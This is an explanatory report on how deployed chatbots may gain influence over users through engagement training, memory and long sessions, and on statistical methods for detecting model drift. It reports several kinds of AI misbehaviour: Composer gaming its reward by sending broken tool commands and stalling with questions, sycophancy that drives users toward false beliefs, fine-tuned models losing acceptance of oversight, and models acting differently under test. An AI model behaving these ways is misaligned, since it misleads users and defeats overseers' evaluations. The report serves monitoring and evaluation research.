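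Meta required candidate versions to pass automated evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies, and used filters to block unsafe messages during use. But *CharacterFlywheel*, unlike the paper on hearts, doesn't report a rate of safety violations. Neither paper reports whether users' beliefs changed, whether they came to depend on the chatbot, or whether they felt better or worse for using it. So these studies provide no evidence on whether training on engagement harmed users in those ways.

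A seven-day test can show that a new version makes people chat more that week, but not whether the extra chatting continues once the novelty wears off, or what it replaces. Someone who stops phoning her sister because a character is always available may do so gradually, over months.

A short test can also understate an effect. MiniMax, which runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* that long-term users often rejected even a better model because a familiar character no longer sounded the same. Some manually switched back to the old version. MiniMax eventually built a way to run tests only on characters that were new to the user. This avoids the resistance, but it also excludes the relationships in which dependence is most likely.

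### How many products learn from their users in 2026?

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has the fastest retraining cycle that a developer has described. It trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

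Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by sending broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulation, so every such trick becomes a kind of bug report. That is a fair point about code, which either runs or doesn't, but someone who makes a bad decision because a chatbot flattered them may never report the problem.

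Cursor runs automated tests before each release, but at one version every five hours, it could release more than 30 versions during a seven-day trial with people.

Other companies sell this kind of training as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets customers connect an open model to their own product, collect feedback on the model's work and retrain it automatically. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it for analysing contracts and valuing businesses. Although these are professional tools, their advice on a contract can influence a decision as much as a conversation with a companion chatbot can.

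Developers of conversational products describe slower loops. Meta released its public versions three to six weeks apart. MiniMax trains repeatedly on feedback from inside its live apps, but from hired annotators who act as users. It found that training directly on raw signals, such as likes or session length, drew models towards controversial or "clickbait" content. It treats session length, after filtering, as a reliable sign of satisfaction, though lonely or compulsive users may also have long sessions.

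Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Chai Research, which runs a chat app, claimed that training on human feedback had raised user retention by over 30%. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, an undated engineering post that names no company, describes reward models that predict whether a user will return. It calls the process "continuous but batched" because the training runs on stored logs between releases.

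None of these developers describes a conversational product that retrains within hours on its ordinary users' reactions, except for the router in OpenAI's GPT-5, which only chooses between models. Many developers probably use such reactions in periodic updates, but they have published too little for anyone to estimate what share do. Publication can also be late, as with Meta's paper on its AI characters, which appeared in March 2026, almost a year after the last test it reports.

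## Does a system gain influence over a person as it learns about them?

Training on users' reactions changes a chatbot for everyone who uses it, whereas memory changes it for one person at a time. A chatbot that has stored notes on a user's debts, her pride in her work and her quarrel with her sister might influence her more than it did on the first day, because it has more information to use. This is hard to test, because a month of daily conversations may make her trust the chatbot more, or tire of it, even if it has stored nothing about her.

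### How personal information reaches the model

Personalization usually works by adding notes about the user to the text that the model continues. Write θ for the model's weights, s for the system prompt, m for the stored information and x for the current conversation. The model then draws its reply y from a probability distribution that depends on all four:

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid s, m, x)$$

A new entry in m can make some replies more likely and others less likely while θ stays the same.

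The notes may be a summary of past chats or a profile that the user filled in. They can also come from other services. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history, and that the Meta AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram. Users don't always decide what the notes include. Audits cited in *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that systems store memories without any explicit action by the user, and that these memories often describe psychological traits.

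The system prompt may also tell the model how to use the notes. In a trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues instructed their personalized chatbots to use personal details subtly and not to say directly that they had access to them. Such instructions can change a chatbot's behaviour even when it has no notes.

### Five days of relationship advice

The trial is the most direct test of whether memory makes a chatbot more influential. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and analysed the 992 who completed all five days. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing their relationships with other people. The control group's chatbot started afresh each day, and the memory group's chatbot received a summary of the earlier conversations. The survey group's chatbot started with a profile of the participant, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro from a long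 questionnaire about their personality, values, work and recent life events.

In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, found it more useful and competent, and described their conversations as more intimate. To separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of memory, let M(n, m) be the mean outcome after n sessions with stored information m. Then

$$M(5, \text{memory}) - M(1, \text{none}) = [M(5, \text{memory}) - M(5, \text{none})] + [M(5, \text{none}) - M(1, \text{none})]$$

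The first bracket is the personalization effect and the second is the exposure effect. Participants rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures. The control group's ratings rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. The trial's estimates of the personalization effect on the fifth day were at most about 0.1 points, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero.

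Akbulut and colleagues also got null results for most of the other comparisons they had preregistered (specified before collecting data). Neither personalized group reported disclosing more, regretted its disclosures more or became more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice. In a final task, participants listed uses for a paperclip with help from an assistant that sometimes suggested impossible ones, and neither personalized group accepted more of the bad suggestions.

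The exception was how comfortable participants felt asking other people for advice. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. The survey group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts, and its difference from the control group was statistically significant for experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made file on someone seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. But they changed their planned analysis of this outcome, so the result needs to be replicated.

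A null result only rules out effects large enough for the trial to detect. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30 (the difference between groups divided by a standard deviation). They ended with about 330 per group. The trial could easily have missed an effect half that size, which would still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The trial is more informative about closeness. Averaged over the five days, its results are compatible with anything from memory lowering closeness by about 0.2 points to raising it by about 0.3, so memory probably had less effect than four more days of use.

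### Hints of an effect

The researchers did find some differences in exploratory comparisons, but they had not preregistered these comparisons or corrected for the number of tests. Even if personalization had no effect, about one in twenty such comparisons would look significant at the usual threshold.

In the paperclip task, the memory group accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group (p = 0.027), counting only physically possible suggestions. Accepting a workable suggestion is sensible, so this is at most a sign of greater receptiveness. The survey group showed no clear difference.

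The memory group may also have disclosed more without noticing. A language model counted the personal details in participants' messages, and the count grew by about 0.25 per session in the memory group and 0.16 in the control group (p = 0.011). The difference in the average count over the whole trial was not quite statistically significant. If the faster growth is real, it could compound over months, because each detail gives the chatbot more to use in the next conversation.

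After the first session, however, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with a profile on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels intrusive when it seems to know someone too soon. But the memory group's chatbot had no memories on the first day. It differed from the control group's only in being instructed to personalize its replies, so that instruction is the likelier cause in that group. Willingness then rose in all groups, and fastest in the survey group.

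The trial can't show how much of the growing closeness came from the AI, because everyone used a chatbot and no comparison group spent the week writing a diary or talking to a friend instead. The topics also changed, from the values behind a good relationship to planning a difficult conversation, which may explain some of the increase in intimacy.

### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer trial, in which 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the model sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing an interest in her life. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity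 that corresponds to this behaviour:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the vector, and λ is the dose, which ranges from −1 (a cold, formal model) to +1 (a very warm one). Participants were also randomly assigned to a model that either could or could not see their earlier chats, and to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

Warmer models left participants sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100), made them feel better understood (by 10 points) and slightly increased their reliance on the model. Attachment was greatest with moderately warm models, because very warm ones put some people off. The model's access to earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the trial, this access also had no effect on social and emotional health,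 but led participants to see the AI more as a friend than a tool.

Participants' responses also changed over time. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about 2 points a week across all conditions. Most of this growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so a three-week trial would have shown much less of it. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and they found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

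Each participant's model had the same weights and the same level of warmth throughout, so the growth in sadness among people whose model had no access to earlier chats can't be influence drift. But the effect of warmth indicates what could happen after an update. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A company that replaces its model with a typical successor may therefore make users more attached, even if it stores nothing new about them.

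### Why some studies find that personalization persuades

Some persuasion experiments have found a clear advantage for personalized messages. Akbulut and colleagues describe one by Matz and co-authors (2024), who had ChatGPT match advertisements, political appeals and health messages to people's psychological profiles, like their personality traits. The matched messages seemed more persuasive to participants than generic ones, and also affected outcomes like how much they were willing to pay or donate. Salvi and co-authors also reported an advantage in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), where the model had personal information about the people it debated. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, no method of personalization added more than one point out of 100.

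These results can all be correct, because the studies differ in what information the model was given and how it had to use it. A personality profile suggests how to pitch a product, whereas age, education and party may reveal little about which argument on housing would convince someone. In the DeepMind trial, the chatbots' task was to give advice without heightening emotions, not to change anyone's mind, and the researchers measured closeness and disclosure.

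How much a profile appears to help also depends on what the personalized version is compared with. A generic advertisement can't adapt to its reader, so one matched to a profile has a large advantage. A chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what the user writes, and after a few minutes it may have learned most of what it needs to argue with her, so a profile would add less. This would help explain why personalization did little in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, though it fits the debates with GPT-4 less well.

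None of the studies lasted long enough to show what happens over years. Most persuasion experiments consist of one message or conversation, and even the four-week trial included only a few hours of chat per person.

### Memory makes some models more agreeable

Effects on the model's answers are much easier to find than effects on people. Jain and colleagues asked 38 students in the United States to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics such as coursework, health and money. The researchers then gave each student's history to five models, either as the full conversations or as a short memory profile, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done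 anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

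In three of the models, a short profile made replies far more sycophantic than the complete conversations it came from did, although it can't have contained more information. Jain and colleagues suggest the cause was the instruction to personalize that accompanied the profile. That explanation would fit the first-day result in the DeepMind trial. If they are right, a developer might reduce sycophancy by rewording that instruction while keeping the memory.

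Adding synthetic conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the user also increased sycophantic replies, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, this was close to the effect of the students' own conversations, so most of that effect may have had nothing to do with who the students were.

Knowledge of the user had a larger effect in politics. Jain and colleagues asked Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain policies with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views on a four-point scale.

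The researchers built the memory profiles themselves because they could not test commercial memory features directly. They measured only the replies, not what the students would have done with the advice.

### Memory can change the reasons a model gives

A user profile can also change how a model argues for its advice, even if the advice still looks sensible. Fang and colleagues collected 422 questions that have no single correct answer and don't depend on who is asking. They put each question to four models, with and without a short statement about the user, such as her age, job or disability.

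A language model labelled each step of the written reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value. For example, the steps in advice on a workplace dispute might be labelled safety, safety and practicality when the user gives no personal information. If the labels become emotional experience, safety and practicality once the user mentions a disability, one label in three has changed. The researchers combined a measure of this kind with the overall change in how often each value appeared.

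Models vary their reasoning from one run to the next, so Fang and colleagues compared the effect of personal information with the effect of meaningless additions such as filler words or extra punctuation:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{memory}} - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here μ is the average change in reasoning and σ is the spread of the changes caused by meaningless additions. All ten kinds of personal information changed the reasoning of all four models more than the meaningless additions did. On the combined measure, d was between 0.35 and 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, and between 0.75 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-4B. Information that the user was transgender or had a disability usually had the largest effects.

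These values of d aren't comparable to the 0.30 that the DeepMind trial was designed to detect, because they measure changes in a model's text relative to the noise in that text, while the trial compares groups of people. Fang and colleagues call their results risk signals rather than direct evidence of harm. But they found that human raters considered the affected answers less helpful, and that further training reduced the changes, though it sometimes weakened the model's other abilities.

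### Long sessions have effects of their own

A model's manner can also shift within one long session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CONTEXTECHO*, using 57 real work sessions, mostly programming, donated by volunteers. They copied a session at different points, asked the model unrelated questions in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

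A model asked about its preferences in a fresh chat would typically reply that it has none, but after hours of work it might choose Python. When researchers gave one long session to 23 models, 17 moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift appeared early, did not keep growing, and remained after the coding software compressed the conversation into a summary to save space. Across 169 such compressions, the average change was 0.03 points.

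The size of the shift is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues had five models judge the replies from the full set of sessions, the judges disagreed even on whether the average shift was towards or away from the usual manner. They agreed more on which models shifted most, and changes also appeared in measures that used no judge. A short reminder restored the usual manner in most models.

Sessions from unrelated projects, and sessions with their contents shuffled, had a similar effect, so the models were responding to working material in general rather than to what they had learned about a particular person. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) proposes that a user's history gradually comes to outweigh her current message. It offers no data, and the early shift in these sessions doesn't fit a gradual process. A chatbot that starts to express preferences might seem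 more like a companion and so become more influential, but Ding and colleagues did not test any effect on users.

### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

A chatbot can mislead someone more and more over time without changing or remembering anything. Prompted by reports of users who became convinced of outlandish ideas over weeks of conversation, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether such users must be reasoning badly. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, they simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

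In the simulation, the user wants to know whether a vaccine is safe. It is, but she starts out undecided. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately, while a sycophantic one claims whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the evidence.

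If she believes the chatbot to be impartial, each reply multiplies her odds by 3/2 in one direction or the other. After n more replies against the vaccine than for it, her odds that it is unsafe are

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = \left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^n$$

A sycophantic chatbot can create a feedback loop. Suppose a simulated user is unsure whether a vaccine is safe and happens to voice a doubt first. The chatbot's reply raises her belief that the vaccine is dangerous from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice a doubt again. Twelve such replies make her more than 99% certain that the vaccine is dangerous, which is false. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that she ever becomes that certain is (2/3)¹², or under 1%. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the simulated users become certain that the vaccine is unsafe. Even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic,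 false certainty is significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which truth to tell. At least one of the two pieces of evidence is misleading 64% of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot can support a user's doubt that often without lying. An impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. Warning the user also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues found that a simulated user remained vulnerable even when she knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how much.

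Chandra and colleagues argue that if even a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, it would be unsurprising if real people were too. But the user in their simulation has no other source of information. A real person can read a leaflet, ask a doctor, or get bored and close the app, and any of these could break the loop. The simulation shows that someone can become certain of something false without reasoning badly, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

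The simulation also suggests how personalization could matter despite the null results in trials. If a memory profile makes a chatbot sycophantic in many more of its replies, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the simulation predicts that more users will end up certain of something false. The DeepMind and four-week trials would probably have missed this, because they mainly measured how people felt about the chatbot and what they disclosed to it, not whether their beliefs were true.

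### What a test with an empty memory misses

A test of Gemini 2.5 Pro from a new account would have found sycophantic advice in 30% of replies, but not the 45-point increase that came with a memory profile. Developers can detect such increases by repeating the same questions with a range of stored profiles. They should also test unrelated text of the same length, to check whether a change comes from knowledge of the user or just from a longer input.

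What a system has learned about a person matters more after an update, because stored memories usually outlast the model that recorded them. The new model may rely more heavily on those memories than its predecessor did, and testing both models with empty memories would not reveal that difference.

Tests with people can err in the opposite direction. If long-standing users rely on a chatbot more than they did in their first week, the cause may be repeated use rather than anything the system has learned about them, as seems to have been the case for most of the changes in the DeepMind trial. The comparison group therefore has to use a frozen copy without memory for just as long. Increased reliance caused by repeated use may still be harmful, and a company that sees its users grow more attached each week has a reason to act even if its system has not changed since release.

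## How can a change in a deployed model be told from noise?

To find out whether an update has changed a chatbot, a tester can put the same questions to the old and new versions, but a chatbot's answers also vary when nothing has changed. Suppose she sends 200 requests for advice in January and again in June, and counts 14 flattering replies the first time and 21 the second. Although the count rose by half, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five if each reply were independent and the true rate had stayed the same. Before she can call it a change, she needs to know how much an unchanged model's replies vary and account for how often she has run the test.

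### Is it the same model?

The cheapest check looks for any sign that the model has changed, without measuring flattery. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities, along with the reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these numbers to monitor models that companies offer through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

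Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they ask for one token in reply. Such a trivial prompt works because most changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or compression, alter nearly all its weights and so shift its probabilities everywhere, if only slightly. However, the numbers also fluctuate when the model stays the same, because the server handles each request alongside other people's and may send it to different hardware. The researchers therefore use a permutation test to find out whether two sets of numbers differ by more than this fluctuation:

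1. Send the prompt N times on each of two dates.
2. For each token i, calculate the average log-probability on the first date, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and on the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
3. Average the size of the differences over all n tokens to get S (the formula is below).
4. Mix the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

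$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If the model has not changed, the S from the real split should be typical of the random splits. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits match the real S, the p-value is 0.002, and the tester can be fairly confident that something changed between the dates.

To measure how sensitive the test is, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by the chance that it ranks a comparison of the original with an altered copy above a comparison of the original with itself, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With ten replies from each version, log-probability tracking scored 0.915. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand.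 The main exception was LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA changes a model far less than the same number of steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and every method had trouble detecting it.

Sending one such request every hour for a year costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. On the same schedule, a method that compares longer replies costs $146 and scored 0.670, and one that repeats 100 algebra questions costs $332 and scored 0.878.

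The researchers then queried 189 live endpoints every hour, for more than four months in all, and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It is uncertain how many were real. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method works only where a provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

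Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens, to zero, so that the model should always give its most probable token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost tied as the most probable, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of them. The researchers found these "border inputs" by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that got more than one answer. They then recorded 50 replies to each as a reference.

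Each later check collects three replies to each of five border inputs. It uses several inputs because an unchanged model that gives two answers equally often will still give the same answer three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. For each input, the test computes a distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often each answer appears in the check and in the reference. It then averages the distance over the five inputs. If both answers were equally common in the reference, this average is expected to be 0.25 for an unchanged model, and it reaches 0.5 when one answer has vanished from the replies to every input.

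On nine open models, this test scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best competing test that also uses only the text scored 0.61 at a similar cost. Chauvin, Lalanne and their co-authors also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. They found eight changes. One matches a public changelog in which the provider Together AI announced that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

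A detected change is not evidence of influence drift, because neither test can distinguish new weights from new server software, and both can flag differences that no user would notice. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. But server problems can also affect users. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's replies in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

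A negative result is limited too, because the test covers only the model behind the API, not the memory, instructions or interface of a chat app. An identity test is most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test. It can also confirm that a frozen release version hosted by someone else has not changed.

### Has its behaviour shifted?

To find out whether a change to a model affects how it treats people, researchers usually ask it many questions before and after the change and have another model grade the answers. Kaplan argues that they often report the resulting rates without the error analysis needed to interpret them. In October 2026 he published an instrument that includes an estimate of its own precision, and tested it on two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

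The instrument starts from "stems", questions that each reveal one tendency, such as whether the model would let its operator stop it. Another model rewrites each stem in six ways. The answers to the six versions tend to agree, so they carry less information than answers to six unrelated questions, and the analysis treats each stem, rather than each answer, as the independent unit. In Kaplan's data, treating every answer as independent would have understated the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three.

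Thirty stems test self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Another thirty test whether it accepts oversight, and 35 single questions from a standard benchmark test whether it refuses harmful requests. A language-model classifier labels an answer aligned if it declines the extra power, accepts the oversight or refuses the request.

The instrument makes a paired comparison, matching each answer from one version with the other version's answer to the same wording. This removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. The classifier's mistakes cancel out if it makes the same ones about both versions. To calculate the margin of error, Kaplan draws 10,000 random sets of stems from the originals and measures how much the difference between versions varies.

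Every version also answers every question twice, which shows how much results vary when the model has not changed. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. When the classifier graded 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so most of the noise came from the models. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the classifier.

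From this noise one can calculate the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

SE is the standard error of the difference. It shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many stems. With 30 stems, the minimum detectable drift for self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning, because its answers in that condition were almost always aligned and varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning.

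Detecting small differences in rare behaviour takes far more data. A study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. The standard test for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, uses only eight questions. Asking them thousands of times gives precise rates for those questions but reveals little about how the model would answer others.

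### Known doses of harmful training

To check that the instrument detects real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, since harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's behavior. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct medical advice alone. If he had compared the copies with the original model instead, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful answers.

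The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 (n.s.) | −4.7 (n.s.) | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 (n.s.) | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 (n.s.) | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

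With reasoning on, the training seemed to have little effect on Qwen until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a drift that grew steadily with the share of harmful answers. The copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful replies to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and to 42% with it off. The 42% figure is probably too low, because the classifier recognized only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

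Kaplan reports that any change in self-interest for that copy with reasoning on was probably smaller than 3 points in either direction, rather than reporting "no drift". But he ran it on a different server from the copy it was compared with, and the unmodified model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers, so the true bound is looser. The bound also doesn't cover the model with reasoning off.

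Even a little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a further experiment, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers drifted by 21 points without reasoning but by only 5 after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning short. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence may also have hidden some of the drift, but less of it. Deception does not seem to explain this, because fewer than 2% of the model's replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers without reasoning. Reasoning may instead give the developer's original safety training a chance to take effect.

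Developers sometimes change this setting, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If other models behave like Qwen, a shorter limit would expose little, but switching reasoning off to save time or money could expose a great deal. A test of a reasoning model should therefore cover every setting users will get.

An overall score can hide drift as well. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven tendencies with 47 stems. Training on harmful advice lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. Picking the largest of seven changes after seeing the results makes false discoveries more likely, so he wrote new questions on these two tendencies and ran the test again. With reasoning on, self-interest fell by 12 points, a smaller drop but clearly real. The change in acceptance of oversight was now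 clear only with reasoning off.

These experiments tested two small models that had been deliberately fine-tuned, not a provider's update. The main question sets also leave out sycophancy and persuasion, the behaviours most relevant to influence on users. The results therefore can't show whether a chatbot has become more flattering, but the same design would work for testing that. A stem might describe a user who insists on a wrong answer three times, and the reply would count as aligned if the model politely kept to the right one.

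A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which no method based on its answers can rule out.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers who have the weights can look for drift inside the model instead. Persona vectors and trait-space monitoring, two versions of this approach, start from responses that show a trait such as power-seeking and responses that do not. The researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two kinds, as Kirk and colleagues did for warmth. They then give the old and new versions the same prompts and measure how far the activity has moved along that direction:

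$$\Delta = (\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}) \cdot v$$

Here $\bar h$ is a version's average internal activity and v is the direction, scaled to a length of one.

Kaplan applied the trait-space monitor of Nghiem and colleagues to his own fine-tuned models. In Qwen, at a dose of 75%, the monitor's power-seeking reading and self-interested behaviour with reasoning off had both reached 71% of their full-dose values. Self-interested behaviour with reasoning on, the default test condition, had barely changed, so the monitor detected a change that the default test missed.

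But harmless training also moved the reading, as it had in the extreme sports experiment. Training on correct medical advice did not make Qwen behave in a more self-interested way, but it shifted the model's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the further shift caused by harmful answers. A developer who saw only the total shift might withdraw a harmless update. To interpret the reading, the developer needs to compare it with the reading from a second copy trained in the same way on harmless data. Two training runs on the same data also gave readings that differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, so one run can't establish a small difference.

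Internal monitoring doesn't necessarily give an earlier warning either. According to Kaplan, the monitor of Nghiem and colleagues distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, but it detected significant drift at about the same point in training as the models' answers became measurably misaligned. The main advantage of internal monitoring is that it doesn't depend on testers asking the right question in the right setting. Outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.5, though they may recover some of the same information by switching off the model's reasoning, where the provider allows that.

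### Repeated tests and false alarms

A deployed system needs testing more than once, and each test is another chance to be wrong. At the 5% level, an unchanged model passes a single test 95% of the time. If a tester runs one test a week and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

She can expect two or three false alarms in that year. If she tracks ten behaviours, she runs 520 tests and can expect 26.

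The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for each weekly test. Dividing 5% by 52 gives about 0.1% per test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to at most 5%. But each test then misses small changes and ignores the results of earlier weeks. If sycophancy has risen slightly, the weekly results will tend to be higher for months without any one of them crossing the threshold.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up such results. It is a control chart, a tool that factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Chauvin and colleagues mention it as an alternative they had not tried. To use it for sycophancy, the tester proceeds as follows:

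1. Each week, put the same questions to the current version and the frozen release version, and subtract the frozen version's rate of sycophantic replies from the current one's.
2. Divide the difference by its standard error, which she knows from null tests. The result, z, averages zero if nothing has changed.
3. Subtract an allowance of 0.5 from z, so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up.
4. Add what remains to last week's total. If the new total is negative, set it to zero.
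5. Raise an alarm when the total passes 5.

In symbols, with $C_0 = 0$,

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

An invented example shows how the total grows.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result z | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Running total C | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

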